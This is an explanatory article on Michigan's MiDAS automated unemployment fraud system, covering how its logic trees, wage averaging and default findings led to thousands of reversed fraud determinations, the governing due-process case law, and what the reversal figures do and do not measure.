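# Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment Fraud System and Automated Benefit Decisions in US States

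## What does it take to decide a benefit claim, and which steps can software take over?

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) began handling claims with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on October 1, 2013. Until August 2015, the agency also used the software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, find them guilty and collect the money, often without an employee weighing the evidence. The agency later reversed most of the findings it reviewed. Indiana and Arkansas had related problems after automating different parts of the decision in other benefit programs, Indiana with call centers and scanned files and Arkansas with a formula for home-care hours.

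### The programs

Unemployment insurance pays temporary weekly benefits to people who have lost work through no fault of their own. The states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands run 53 separate programs under broad federal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). State taxes on employers pay for nearly all benefits outside recessions, and a federal payroll tax pays for administration. In fiscal 2025 the average benefit was $464 a week and the average claim lasted 15.4 weeks.

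To qualify, a worker needs enough recent earnings and must be able to work, available for work and actively looking. Quitting without good cause or being dismissed for misconduct usually ends the entitlement. These conditions apply for as long as the payments last. Michigan claimants answer questions every two weeks by telephone or online, and an untruthful answer can bring penalties, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by people whom the UIA had accused.

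Eligibility for the other programs depends mainly on need. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, also pays for home care, in which aides help older and disabled people bathe, dress and eat so that they can stay out of a nursing home. For home care, the agency decides both whether someone qualifies and how many hours of help that person gets. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), widely known as food stamps, helps poor households buy groceries. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) gives states federal grants that they can spend on cash aid to poor families with children. Congress created it in 1996 to replace Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC).

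### From flag to collection

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) sets out the steps in deciding whether to take unemployment benefits back from someone. The Department sent it to the states two months after Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings and presented it as a reminder of existing requirements.

The review of a claim begins with a flag, raised when an employer objects, someone calls a fraud hotline, or a cross-match (a computer comparison of claim files with another database, such as the federal directory of new hires) finds a conflict. A flag means only that two records seem to disagree. For example, if an employer lays a worker off in mid-February and the worker draws benefits in March, the files will show wages and benefits in the same calendar quarter even though the worker has done nothing wrong.

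The agency has to gather facts. The Department requires staff to check a match independently, contact the person, explain the conflict and allow a reasonable time for a reply. Payments continue in the meantime, because the agency must presume that someone already found eligible still is. The agency then issues a determination, its formal decision, which becomes final if nobody protests in time. The determination must be in writing and give the facts, the legal basis, the possible penalties and how to appeal. In Michigan the claimant had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes between people and agencies.

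Collection is the last step, and a state may not start it before making the determination. States usually collect by deducting from later benefits, intercepting tax refunds or suing. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Overpayments*, a comparison of state laws, some states can also take lottery winnings or suspend a debtor's professional license.

If staff check the facts after a mistaken flag, the worker only has to deal with a phone call. If nobody checks, the worker can lose a tax refund, and the only remaining safeguard is an appeal that the worker has to know about.

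### Flagging, recommending and deciding

States have reasons to automate some of this work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the estimated rate of improper payments in unemployment insurance has exceeded 10 percent in 17 of the past 20 years, and the Labor Department has pressed states to use cross-matching. Software is also well suited to much of the work, such as calculating weekly benefits from past wages and printing and mailing letters.

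What software does with a case can go to quite different lengths. It may only flag, which changes whose file an employee opens and leaves the outcome alone. It may recommend, proposing a result that an employee can accept or reject. Or it may decide, so that the result takes effect unless somebody objects. The written specification for MiDAS had settings close to these. The agency could leave a type of issue entirely to staff, have the system lead the adjudication, or have the system adjudicate it automatically. The last of these is auto-adjudication: software takes a case from flag to determination by fixed rules. (How much staff involvement the word allows was a matter of dispute in court.)

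It is hard to tell whether software is recommending or deciding, because that depends on what the employee reviewing its output can do. The output is a recommendation if the reviewer has the file, some time and the authority to disagree. A reviewer who must apply the same rules as the software adds little to the decision. In Michigan, staff could issue fraud determinations themselves, but they had to use the same logic trees, the chains of if-then rules that turned an answer, or a missing answer, into a result. A formula that sets the size of a benefit can also leave the employee without a say. A nurse may spend an hour questioning a patient and still have no control over the number of hours of care the formula produces.

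A simple rule can decide a case as completely as any statistical model could. For example, a few lines of code can treat an unanswered letter as an admission.

### Why fraud is harder to decide than overpayment

An overpayment occurs when someone receives benefits they aren't entitled to, whether by mistake or by fraud. To establish one, the agency has to find out what happened, such as whether the person worked in a given week and how much they earned. Good records can often answer these questions.

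To establish fraud under Michigan law, the agency must also find that an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission caused the claimant to be overpaid. A misstatement is material if it is relevant to the claimant's right to benefits, which a misspelled street name would not be. Whether it was intentional depends on what the claimant knew and meant, which wage records don't show.

People can be overpaid for many innocent reasons. Some claimants mistakenly fail to tell the agency they have gone back to work, or are confused by work-search rules, according to the National Employment Law Project (2023), a group that campaigns for workers. Others report take-home pay where the form asks for gross pay. Employers and the agency can also make errors. In a database, all of these mistakes may look the same as deliberate false statements.

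An overpayment has much harsher consequences when it is ruled fraudulent than when it is ruled innocent. Federal law requires a penalty of at least 15 percent of the overpayment in fraud cases, and states may charge more. In the MiDAS years, Michigan charged a penalty of four times the overpayment once the overpayment reached $500, plus interest of 1 percent a month, so a claimant overpaid $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. Under Michigan law, a claimant who intentionally makes a false statement to obtain benefits also loses the right to benefits for that benefit year, even if the statement brought in no money. For innocent overpayments, Michigan is among the states that may waive repayment when the agency caused the error or when collecting would be inequitable. As of 2022, it could withhold up to 20 percent of a person's later benefits to recover an innocent overpayment and up to 100 percent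 to recover a fraudulent one.

An agency that treats overpayment and fraud as one question will do serious harm even when it calculates the overpayment correctly. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, says many states commonly label most overpayments fraud on little evidence of intent. The U.S. Department of Labor was worried enough about the same problem to address it in its 2015 letter. It reasoned that conflicting accounts call for judgments about credibility and intent, so agency staff, not an automated system, must make the finding of fraud.

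### What the Constitution requires

The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law, which mainly requires notice and a fair chance to be heard. The leading case on public benefits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a suit by New York City residents on AFDC and on the state's own relief program. Before the city stopped payments, a caseworker discussed the doubts with the recipient and a supervisor reviewed the recommendation. The city then sent a letter that gave its reasons and allowed seven days to ask a higher official for a review, with a written statement if the recipient wished. A full hearing was available after the payments stopped.

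The Court held that recipients were entitled to a hearing before their benefits were cut off. Welfare was a statutory entitlement, closer to property than to charity, and a recipient wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak to the person deciding, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. The majority put particular weight on speaking in person. Where honesty is in question, Justice Brennan wrote, written submissions are "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision."

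Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, with little hope of recovering the money. The majority accepted that cost, but the Court was less willing to do so six years later.

*Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, concerned a man whose federal disability benefits had stopped after a state agency concluded that he had recovered. He wanted a *Goldberg* hearing beforehand. The Court refused, and in doing so set out the test that courts still use. They weigh:

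- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much additional safeguards would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a wrongful cutoff was likely to hurt less. The decision usually rested on doctors' reports and seldom on a witness's honesty. Eldridge had already received a good deal of process. The agency mailed him a questionnaire, as Michigan later did with its claimants, but it also consulted his physician and a psychiatric consultant, told him its tentative conclusion and reasons, and invited more evidence. The rules entitled him to see his file.

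The parties could put the reversal rate for disability decisions at 58.6 percent, counting only reconsidered decisions that people appealed, or at 3.3 percent overall. Justice Powell called such figures relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage.

Neither case involved an unemployment agency accusing someone of fraud. On the *Mathews* factors, such an accusation seems closer to *Goldberg*, because the accused can lose far more than the benefits and the decision depends on whether they were honest. Two points favor the agency. Unemployment benefits, like the disability benefits in *Mathews*, do not depend on poverty, and under *Mathews*, courts must give substantial weight to administrators' good-faith judgment about their procedures. The similarity to *Goldberg* does not necessarily require a full hearing before every determination, and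 the U.S. Department of Labor does not ask for one. It asks that claimants learn what the agency has against them and get an opportunity to rebut it before the agency decides.

All of this depends on the person knowing about the case. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts in one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would bar later claims by the beneficiaries. The bank announced the proceeding in a local newspaper, as state law allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court required notice "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances," to reach the people affected. It accepted newspaper notice for beneficiaries whom the bank could not identify or find, but held that the bank should have written to those whose addresses it had. The standard does not guarantee that every notice arrives, but when an agency posts a message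 to a former claimant's online account, it matters whether the agency has any reason to think the person still checks it.

### Fair hearings and merit staff

Congress had written protections into unemployment insurance well before *Goldberg*. Under section 303 of the Social Security Act (Social Security Administration, *Provisions of State Laws*), a state receives federal money for administration only if its law offers a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to everyone whose claim it denies. The Secretary of Labor can stop the money if a state doesn't comply. This sanction is severe and awkward because the same money pays for the offices that serve claimants.

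Section 303 also requires states to staff these programs on a merit basis, hiring and keeping employees for their qualifications rather than their political connections. The requirement dates from 1939, according to The Century Foundation's *Merit Staffing in State Employment Service and Unemployment Insurance Programs*. The foundation, a think tank, defends it as a guarantee of impartial and accountable service. The requirement governs how states choose their staff, and Congress in 1939 had no reason to consider whether software could do the work instead. When the Labor Department reserved fraud findings for staff in 2015, it relied on another part of the same paragraph, which requires states to use methods that ensure full payment of benefits "when due."

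Medicaid and SNAP have hearing and merit-staff rules of their own, and the federal Medicaid regulations require hearings to meet the *Goldberg* standard. TANF is looser, since the 1996 law lets states contract the work out to private organizations.

Indiana was the first of the three states to change its system. It signed a contract with IBM at the end of December 2006. In October 2007, starting with one group of counties, it began to move applications for Medicaid, food stamps and TANF from local caseworkers to call centers and scanned files that the contractor ran. Michigan's system made automatic fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. In Arkansas, nurses used their own judgment to set the weekly hours of Medicaid home care until 2016, when the state began to use Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which assigned each person to a category with a fixed number of hours.

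## How did MiDAS decide that someone had committed fraud?

MiDAS followed rules that people had fixed in advance, and it could take a case from the first flag to the seizure of a tax refund. It compared records, sent out a form and chose the next step based on what came back. It used no machine learning, and it did not study past cases or estimate how likely someone was to have cheated. In the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, who heard the federal suit by accused claimants, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence."

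FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, and a consultant on the project argued that auto-adjudication was a "myth" and that the software used no artificial intelligence. Lawson answered that the claimants had never said it used artificial intelligence. The claimants objected to the rigid use of logic trees.

The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, which Lawson issued in December 2020, gives the fullest account of the process. He wrote both opinions before any trial, using depositions, contracts and claim files, and the two sides still disputed some of the facts.

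### How a case began

Employers report each worker's pay to the UIA every quarter. MiDAS matched these reports to benefit claims by Social Security number and flagged people whose employers had paid them in a quarter when they also drew benefits. Such overlaps often don't involve fraud. When an employer objected to a claim on paper, for example by saying that the worker had quit, a staff member could open the case by hand.

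A flag could affect payments before the claimant had answered any questions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that MiDAS's programming allowed payments to be stopped when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact. The software could also create an "issue" on the claim, which established any overpayments and fraud penalties, and send a questionnaire to resolve the conflict. Stopping payments then appears to conflict with the federal rule that they continue while the agency investigates.

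The agency also had MiDAS review claims from the six preceding years. Peter Kotula, a lawyer for the state, confirmed this at a court hearing and told the judge that the review would reach "the Great Recession period," according to *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a newspaper story reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet. Claims had been unusually high in those years, so the software had many files to search. Many of these claimants had stopped drawing benefits long before and had no reason to expect a letter from the agency.

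### Income spreading

Unemployment benefits are weekly, but a quarterly wage report does not show what someone earned in a particular week. The UIA therefore asked employers to itemize pay for each of the 13 weeks in the quarter. When an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally over all 13 weeks, a method called income spreading.

A hypothetical worker, Ana, earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She collects $300 in benefits in each of the other seven weeks and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer gives the state only her quarterly total, $7,800. MiDAS divides that by 13 and assigns her $600 in earnings for every week, including the seven when she had no work. If $600 is enough to disqualify her from benefits for a week, she appears to owe 7 × $300 = $2,100. A fraud finding adds a penalty of four times that amount,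 $8,400, for a total of $10,500.

The formula also understates Ana's pay for her first six weeks, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no benefits for those weeks.

The same thing can happen to someone who finds work late in a quarter. According to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed*, a woman it calls Sue started a job on Valentine's Day 2014. The state's computer divided her pay for January through March by 13. The agency then told her she had illegally obtained about $2,200 in benefits and also owed $9,000 in penalties.

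Khadija Cole, one of the five plaintiffs in the federal suit, provides the best documented example. She drew benefits from March 1 to June 28, 2014. In February 2015 MiDAS sent her a questionnaire about unreported wages. She did not reply, and two weeks later the system recorded fraud. The agency's notice had her earning exactly $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. That is 13 weeks, and 13 × $733.45 comes to $9,534.85, presumably the total her employer had reported. The agency charged her as follows:

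- $362 in benefits for each week, or 13 × $362 = $4,706
- a fourfold penalty, or 4 × $4,706 = $18,824
- $23,530 altogether, before interest

Lawson's opinion on the FAST motion gives the total as $24,530, but the parts add up to $1,000 less. A separate finding about vacation pay in one week of March raised the agency's assessments to $4,950 in overpayments and $19,346 in penalties.

Cole may have committed fraud, since she admitted it during her later bankruptcy and accepted a judgment in the agency's favor. Thirteen identical weekly earnings figures could also reflect a steady salary. Lawson nevertheless counted them as evidence that the agency had flagged her through income spreading. If it had, it knew her earnings for the quarter but not for any single week.

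He wrote that spreading pay over a quarter was not "inherently problematic" as a way to investigate an overpayment, but that a fraud finding based on nothing else was "neither fair nor impartial." The distinction is sound, because an examiner can use an average to decide which weeks to ask about, but for little else.

The agency averaged some claimants' pay over 13 weeks, but MiDAS could record fraud when a claimant averaged her own. Theresa Martin had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks, and she reported half of each check as her weekly income, according to the newspaper Northern Express. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the figures did not match. MiDAS recorded fraud, and Martin needed a year and a half to clear herself.

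### The questionnaire

After the flag, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, Form 1713. Staff could carry out any other step in a fraud case themselves, but only the software could generate this form.

It had two questions. The first was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The second was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", with eight possible answers:

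1. The claimant needed the money.
2. The claimant had not yet received the pay when reporting for benefits.
3. The claimant reported net pay instead of gross.
4. The claimant did not understand how to report earnings or the reason for leaving a job.
5. The claimant thought the employer would report the earnings.
6. Someone else certified for the claimant.
7. Someone else filed the claim.
8. Other.

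Answers 1, 6 and 7 led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had denied any intent to deceive in response to the first question.

This rule is hard to defend for answer 1. Nearly everyone who applies for unemployment benefits needs the money, including those who are entitled to it. The question is also worded as if the claimant believed they were entitled to the benefits, and someone who believed that was at most mistaken. Answers 6 and 7 are more suspicious because another person may have been misusing the claim. But a relative may also have been helping someone who struggled with the telephone system. An examiner would need to ask who had helped and why, and the form gave MiDAS no way to do that.

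In March 2020, long after the automatic findings had stopped, the answer about needing money could still lead to a fraud accusation, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*. The center, a Detroit legal advocacy group that sued the agency, was relaying a report by the news outlet Bridge Michigan.

Form 1713 also gave claimants less information than the questionnaires it replaced. The older forms included facts about the allegation, asked for handwritten replies, and warned that failing to respond would result in a fraud finding. Form 1713 omitted the facts and the warning, and its multiple-choice answers suited a program that could process only fixed responses.

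### Silence as proof of intent

Claimants had 10 days to respond if they had chosen paperless contact and 14 if they used the mail. If they did not respond in time, the logic tree could only lead to a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Most of the fraud cases that U.S. Department of Labor reviewers examined in 2015 were decided this way.

People may fail to answer a letter because they have moved, deleted an email or mistaken a form for a duplicate. None of these reasons shows what they knew when they claimed benefits, perhaps years earlier. MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether someone had meant to deceive.

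An agency with thousands of cases can't wait forever for replies, and the UIA's approach resembled the default judgments that courts enter against people who ignore a lawsuit. But courts first require evidence that the defendant received the papers, and the UIA did little to check whether people had received its notices.

MiDAS posted the questionnaire to the claimant's online account, if there was one. Paperless claimants also received a generic email asking them to check the account, which did not mention eligibility or fraud. MiDAS mailed the form to everyone else at their last postal address on file. The agency did not check whether former claimants still used their old addresses. The post office frequently returned letters as undeliverable, but the agency did not record this in MiDAS, which kept mailing to the same addresses. The Labor Department found that the agency also failed to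 monitor undeliverable email or check systematically whether claimants had opened their accounts.

Andrew Gerdes, a Lansing bankruptcy lawyer, argued in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (2016) that no court would accept service of legal papers under such conditions.

Claimants were responsible for keeping their contact details current, and some had more access to the agency's messages than they claimed. Cole said she had received no emails, questionnaires or notices, but the agency's records showed that someone had often logged in to her account, both before the first questionnaire and after the second finding. Such evidence weakens an individual's complaint about notice, but it doesn't make a failure to respond a better test of intent.

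### Missing records

Some people had given the agency the right information, but MiDAS did not have it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017) reports that the Detroit Free Press obtained internal records and appeal rulings that pointed to a fault in moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe into the new system.

Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013, less than two months before MiDAS went live. He reported this accurately, and the agency denied him benefits, as it normally does when someone quits. MiDAS then produced a fraud finding against him. At the hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that there had been no fraud, and the administrative law judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system." In July, another judge dismissed a fraud allegation because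 MiDAS could not read the fact-finding information.

Newer documents could also go missing. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a separate system for scanned files. MiDAS could not read files there, so nobody processed the information, and a judge reversed the fraud finding in January 2015. CSG Government Solutions, the agency's consultant, had written in September 2014 that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS." CSG had also reported in May 2014 that the documents behind older earnings cases were often no longer available.

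Gregory Saltzman opened a new claim in October 2013 without registering for work, which he had to do to receive benefits. The system did not detect this and paid him until February. The agency then accused him of fraud. The judge called the agency's evidence "laughable, were it not such a serious matter," because failing to register could not have improved anyone's chances of being paid.

Agency officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the data transfer. The rulings establish that records were missing in particular cases, and CSG's reports suggest that the problem was wider, but neither source gives the number of fraud findings it caused. Any missing records were more dangerous because the logic tree treated missing answers as guilt, even if the claimant had replied and the reply was unread in another system.

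### Who made the decision

MiDAS kept a log of the stages in each case, from "created" and "opened" through "pending fact finding" and "pending adjudication" to "determination issued" and "issue closed." Each entry showed who had moved the case to that stage. Kristine Kratz, a UIA employee, testified that the word "batch" in place of a name meant that MiDAS had made the change automatically.

Cole's log shows a typical way that employees and software could divide the work. In the vacation-pay case, an employee with the username "puskarm" received and opened the matter, and "batch" handled the later stages, including the decision. In both her cases, the software went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. MiDAS usually made its determinations at night, and the "batch" entries in another plaintiff's file fell between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness had still concluded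 that an examiner made those findings.

The extent of human involvement in these decisions became a central dispute. A state report described MiDAS as designed to operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) summarizes a process in which no human took part, because the federal appeals court had to accept the complaint as true at that early stage of the suit. The plaintiffs later dropped that claim and argued that human oversight was cursory at best. FAST and CSG maintained that examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases.

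Lawson thought the contractors' point mattered less than they supposed, because staff had to follow the same logic trees. If a claimant had not returned the questionnaire, the tree required a fraud finding no matter who applied it. One examiner swore that she would have considered a plaintiff's answers if he had responded. That may well be true, but it would have helped only people who replied. An employee's name in the log therefore shows who completed a step, but it is weak evidence that anyone weighed the facts.

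### Two notices with the same title

Once MiDAS had recorded fraud by default, it issued three documents. The first two were both titled "Notice of Determination" and had the same form number, 1302. One gave the agency's reason for believing it had overpaid the claimant, such as an unreported wage or a voluntary resignation. The other said that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. Neither mentioned the other, and they often had different case numbers. A claimant could easily have mistaken the second for a copy of the first.

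The fraud notice did not explain why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally. Patti Jo Cahoo's notice, dated May 27, 2015, stated that her actions indicated deceit. It also ended benefits on any claim active on January 5, 2013, more than two years earlier, and canceled the wages on which she had based her claim. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reports that Tony Paris, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, complained that the determinations did not indicate where the underlying discrepancy came from.

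An administrative law judge made a similar criticism in the case of a crane operator named Di Gregorio, from whom the agency had demanded $33,000. The agency's only evidence was that he had failed to report his earnings properly for about five weeks in 2012. The judge said that this could have been a mistake and that the agency had never identified a false statement. Gerdes reported that a state appeals commission found that the judge had exceeded his authority and reversed his ruling. Di Gregorio's wife said that another demand, for $6,000, arrived weeks after the judge had ruled for her husband, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*.

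The notices gave the 30-day deadline for a protest but did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, which people who had missed the earlier letters needed to know. With 10 or 14 days to return the questionnaire and 30 days to protest, an accusation could become final about six weeks after MiDAS first sent the form. Some cases took longer, such as Cahoo's, in which the questionnaire went out a year before the finding.

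### The bill and the collection

The third document listed the overpayments and the penalty. On a first finding of fraud, the penalty was twice the overpayment if it was under $500 and four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more. On a repeat finding, the penalty was four times the overpayment regardless of the amount. On a first finding, someone overpaid $499 therefore owed $1,497, including the overpayment itself, while someone overpaid $500 owed $2,500. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a nonprofit group, calls the fourfold penalty by far the highest in the nation.

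Claimants who sued in state court alleged that the agency added separate overpayments together to reach the higher rate, and that it broke state law by charging interest on penalties as well as on benefits. Their complaint is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Appellant's Appendix, Volume One* (2021). At 1 percent a month, interest on Cole's 13 weeks of benefits alone would be about $47 a month, compared with $235 on benefits and penalties together.

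If nobody protested within 30 days, MiDAS automatically issued a letter, Form 1088, demanding the benefits, the penalty and the interest. If the claimant still did not pay, the software sent requests to the Internal Revenue Service and the state to intercept tax refunds. When the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the person's wages. Two of the five federal plaintiffs said they first learned of the accusation when their refunds were seized.

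According to Gerdes, when someone who owed a fraud debt filed for bankruptcy, the agency would usually ask the court not to discharge the debt or its penalty, and might argue that its own determination had already settled the question of fraud. In *Green*, a 2016 case, a federal bankruptcy judge in western Michigan refused to treat a UIA finding as settling that question. The agency had held no hearing and had not identified the examiner, and the judge found no evidence of whether the examiner had considered the debtor's answers.

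## How often was MiDAS wrong, and what do the figures measure?

Michigan eventually reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from the MiDAS period and reversed 43,928 of them, or 70 percent. The 93 percent figure in many accounts comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases that the agency described as decided by the computer. Neither percentage is the share of accused people who had been honest, although people have often quoted both that way.

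### The first review

The UIA stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and re-examined a small number of past ones late that year. In 2016 it spent about seven months reviewing a much larger group under U.S. Department of Labor oversight, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency reviewed 22,427 of these and reversed 20,965 (93 percent), leaving 1,462 in place.

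More than 31,000 of the 53,633 cases had not been reviewed again. The reversals so far came to 39 percent of all the cases, and the true error rate could have been anywhere above that.

The reviewed cases were also unrepresentative of the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (January 2017) described the remaining cases as ones that the computer had identified but that later involved staff and contact with the claimant. The agency had therefore begun with the findings most likely to be wrong.

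Coverage soon blurred the distinction between the reviewed cases and all of the state's fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State review* explained that the agency had examined only some of the cases, but its headline applied the 93 percent figure to the state's fraud findings in general. A later University of Michigan article, *Built by humans. Ruled by computers*, said that about 50,000 people were accused and that more than 90 percent of the accusations were false. That would be over 45,000 false accusations, more than twice as many as the first review had found.

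### The rest of the cases

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported on the remainder in May 2017. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. It upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent of those reviewed.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its final tally on August 11 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of the 62,784 unappealed cases, a computer program had resolved 40,195, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of these. The program had started the other 22,589 and then referred them to investigators, and reviewers reversed 44 percent of those.

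The two rates combine as follows:

- 85 percent of 40,195 is about 34,170
- 44 percent of 22,589 is about 9,940
- together that is about 44,100 reversals, or 70 percent of 62,784

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the exact number of reversals as 43,928. The small difference comes from rounding the two percentages. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) rounds the number to 44,000.

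| Reported | Source | Cases | Reviewed | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Michigan Building Trades | Decided by computer | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | Some staff involvement, review still under way | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | Decided by computer | 40,195 | about 34,170 | 85% |
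| August 2017 | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,940 | 44% |
| August 2017 | MIRS News Service | All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The August rows take in the earlier reviews, so the rows do not add up to a grand total.

In May the agency said the computer had decided more than 20,000 cases and staff had some involvement in about 28,000 others. By August it counted 40,195 cases as decided by the computer, and the total number of cases had grown by more than 12,000. The agency did not explain either change. If the 40,195 include all 22,427 cases from the first review, reviewers must have reversed about 74 percent of the other 17,768, well below the rate in the first group.

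Cases that reached an investigator probably differed from the start, since more of them involved contact with the claimant, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure how much investigators improved decisions. Still, at 44 percent, many unsupported findings remained even when a person was involved.

### Cases, claims and people

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General published two audits in 2016, one on MiDAS in February and one on services to claimants in April (*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services*, 2018). The April audit, which Gerdes quotes, counted 60,324 determinations and redeterminations of fraud on 47,350 claims between October 2013 and March 2015. The agency reported fewer cases, 53,633, for a period five months longer. The auditor was probably counting documents, and a single case can produce both a determination and a later redetermination.

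In the federal suit, Judge Lawson read a spreadsheet from the state as listing 67,740 individuals whose fraud cases had involved MiDAS in some way. The agency's figures suggest that the spreadsheet listed cases rather than people. The agency counted 62,784 cases that nobody appealed and 4,955 that had been through an appeal, a total of 67,739, one fewer than the number in court. It put the number of people at 49,910 and noted that one person could have several cases.

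Reporters have also counted cases as people. The Associated Press (2017) wrote that the system had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, apparently on the basis of the 20,965 reversed cases. Charette's widely cited article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, refers to more than 34,000 wrongly accused people, which matches 85 percent of the 40,195 computer-decided cases. Counting cases as people inflates that figure, while leaving out nearly 10,000 reversals in cases that investigators handled lowers it. The agency reported reversals only by case, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

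### How many cases did the computer decide alone?

The agency also gave a much lower estimate of the computer's role. When it settled an earlier federal suit in February 2017, it agreed to review the findings made during the period of auto-adjudication. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency chose to review every fraud determination from that period, although it estimated that only about 14.8 percent had potentially resulted from what the plaintiffs in that suit called auto-adjudication.

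That would be roughly 10,000 cases out of 67,740. But by the time of the settlement the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases it described as auto-adjudicated, and six months later it counted 40,195 resolved by a computer program. These figures cannot all be based on the same definition.

Lawson did not explain how the agency reached 14.8 percent. The agency may have counted only cases in which no employee worked on any stage. That count would exclude Khadija Cole's vacation-pay case, which an employee opened but the software decided, without anyone judging whether she meant to deceive. The plaintiffs before Lawson used the term for any case that passed through MiDAS's automated process, regardless of what staff did. By that definition the share was 100 percent, and Lawson saw no apparent dispute that everyone on the list had been subject to the decision trees in some way.

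The low estimate of the fully automatic share is a limited defense of the agency, because it means that staff took part in more of the reversed findings. If 14.8 percent of the 62,784 reviewed cases, about 9,300, were fully automatic, and reviewers reversed every one, they still reversed about 34,600 of the 53,500 cases in which staff had taken some part, or 65 percent.

### What a reversal means

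The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to answer the questionnaire. They concluded that not answering was not evidence of lying, so they did not need to decide whether the claimant had been truthful.

This rule probably accounts for a large part of the reversals. In the auditor's sample of 60 fraud determinations, 46 (77 percent) concerned claimants who had not answered the agency's first request for information. The sample is small, and the 46 determinations involved only 22 people, so it can't support a precise estimate for the whole group. The penalties on those 22 people totaled $184,795, an average of about $8,400 each.

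The agency's report in May 2017 gives reasons for the 6,872 reversals it had made that year:

- 72 percent: the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter
- 15 percent: reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new
- 7.5 percent: the agency had received information after its original decision
- 5 percent: there had been no overpayment
- 0.5 percent: the state's hearing office had sent the case back

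Reviewers reversed the averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many did not. Some claimants whose cases were reversed may have worked and drawn benefits in the same week without reporting the work. Others may have been like the worker who earned everything in the first six weeks of the quarter. The reviewers were right to reverse these cases because they could not tell the two groups apart without weekly records.

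Only the 5 percent, about 340 cases, were findings that the claimant had received nothing improperly. The agency went further in August, saying that in most of the reversals in its latest review, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the May figures, because where an average was the only evidence of a claimant's weekly earnings, the agency lacked proof of both the overpayment and the intent. The May figures cover only part of the review, so the August statement could still be true, but the agency did not publish a breakdown to support it.

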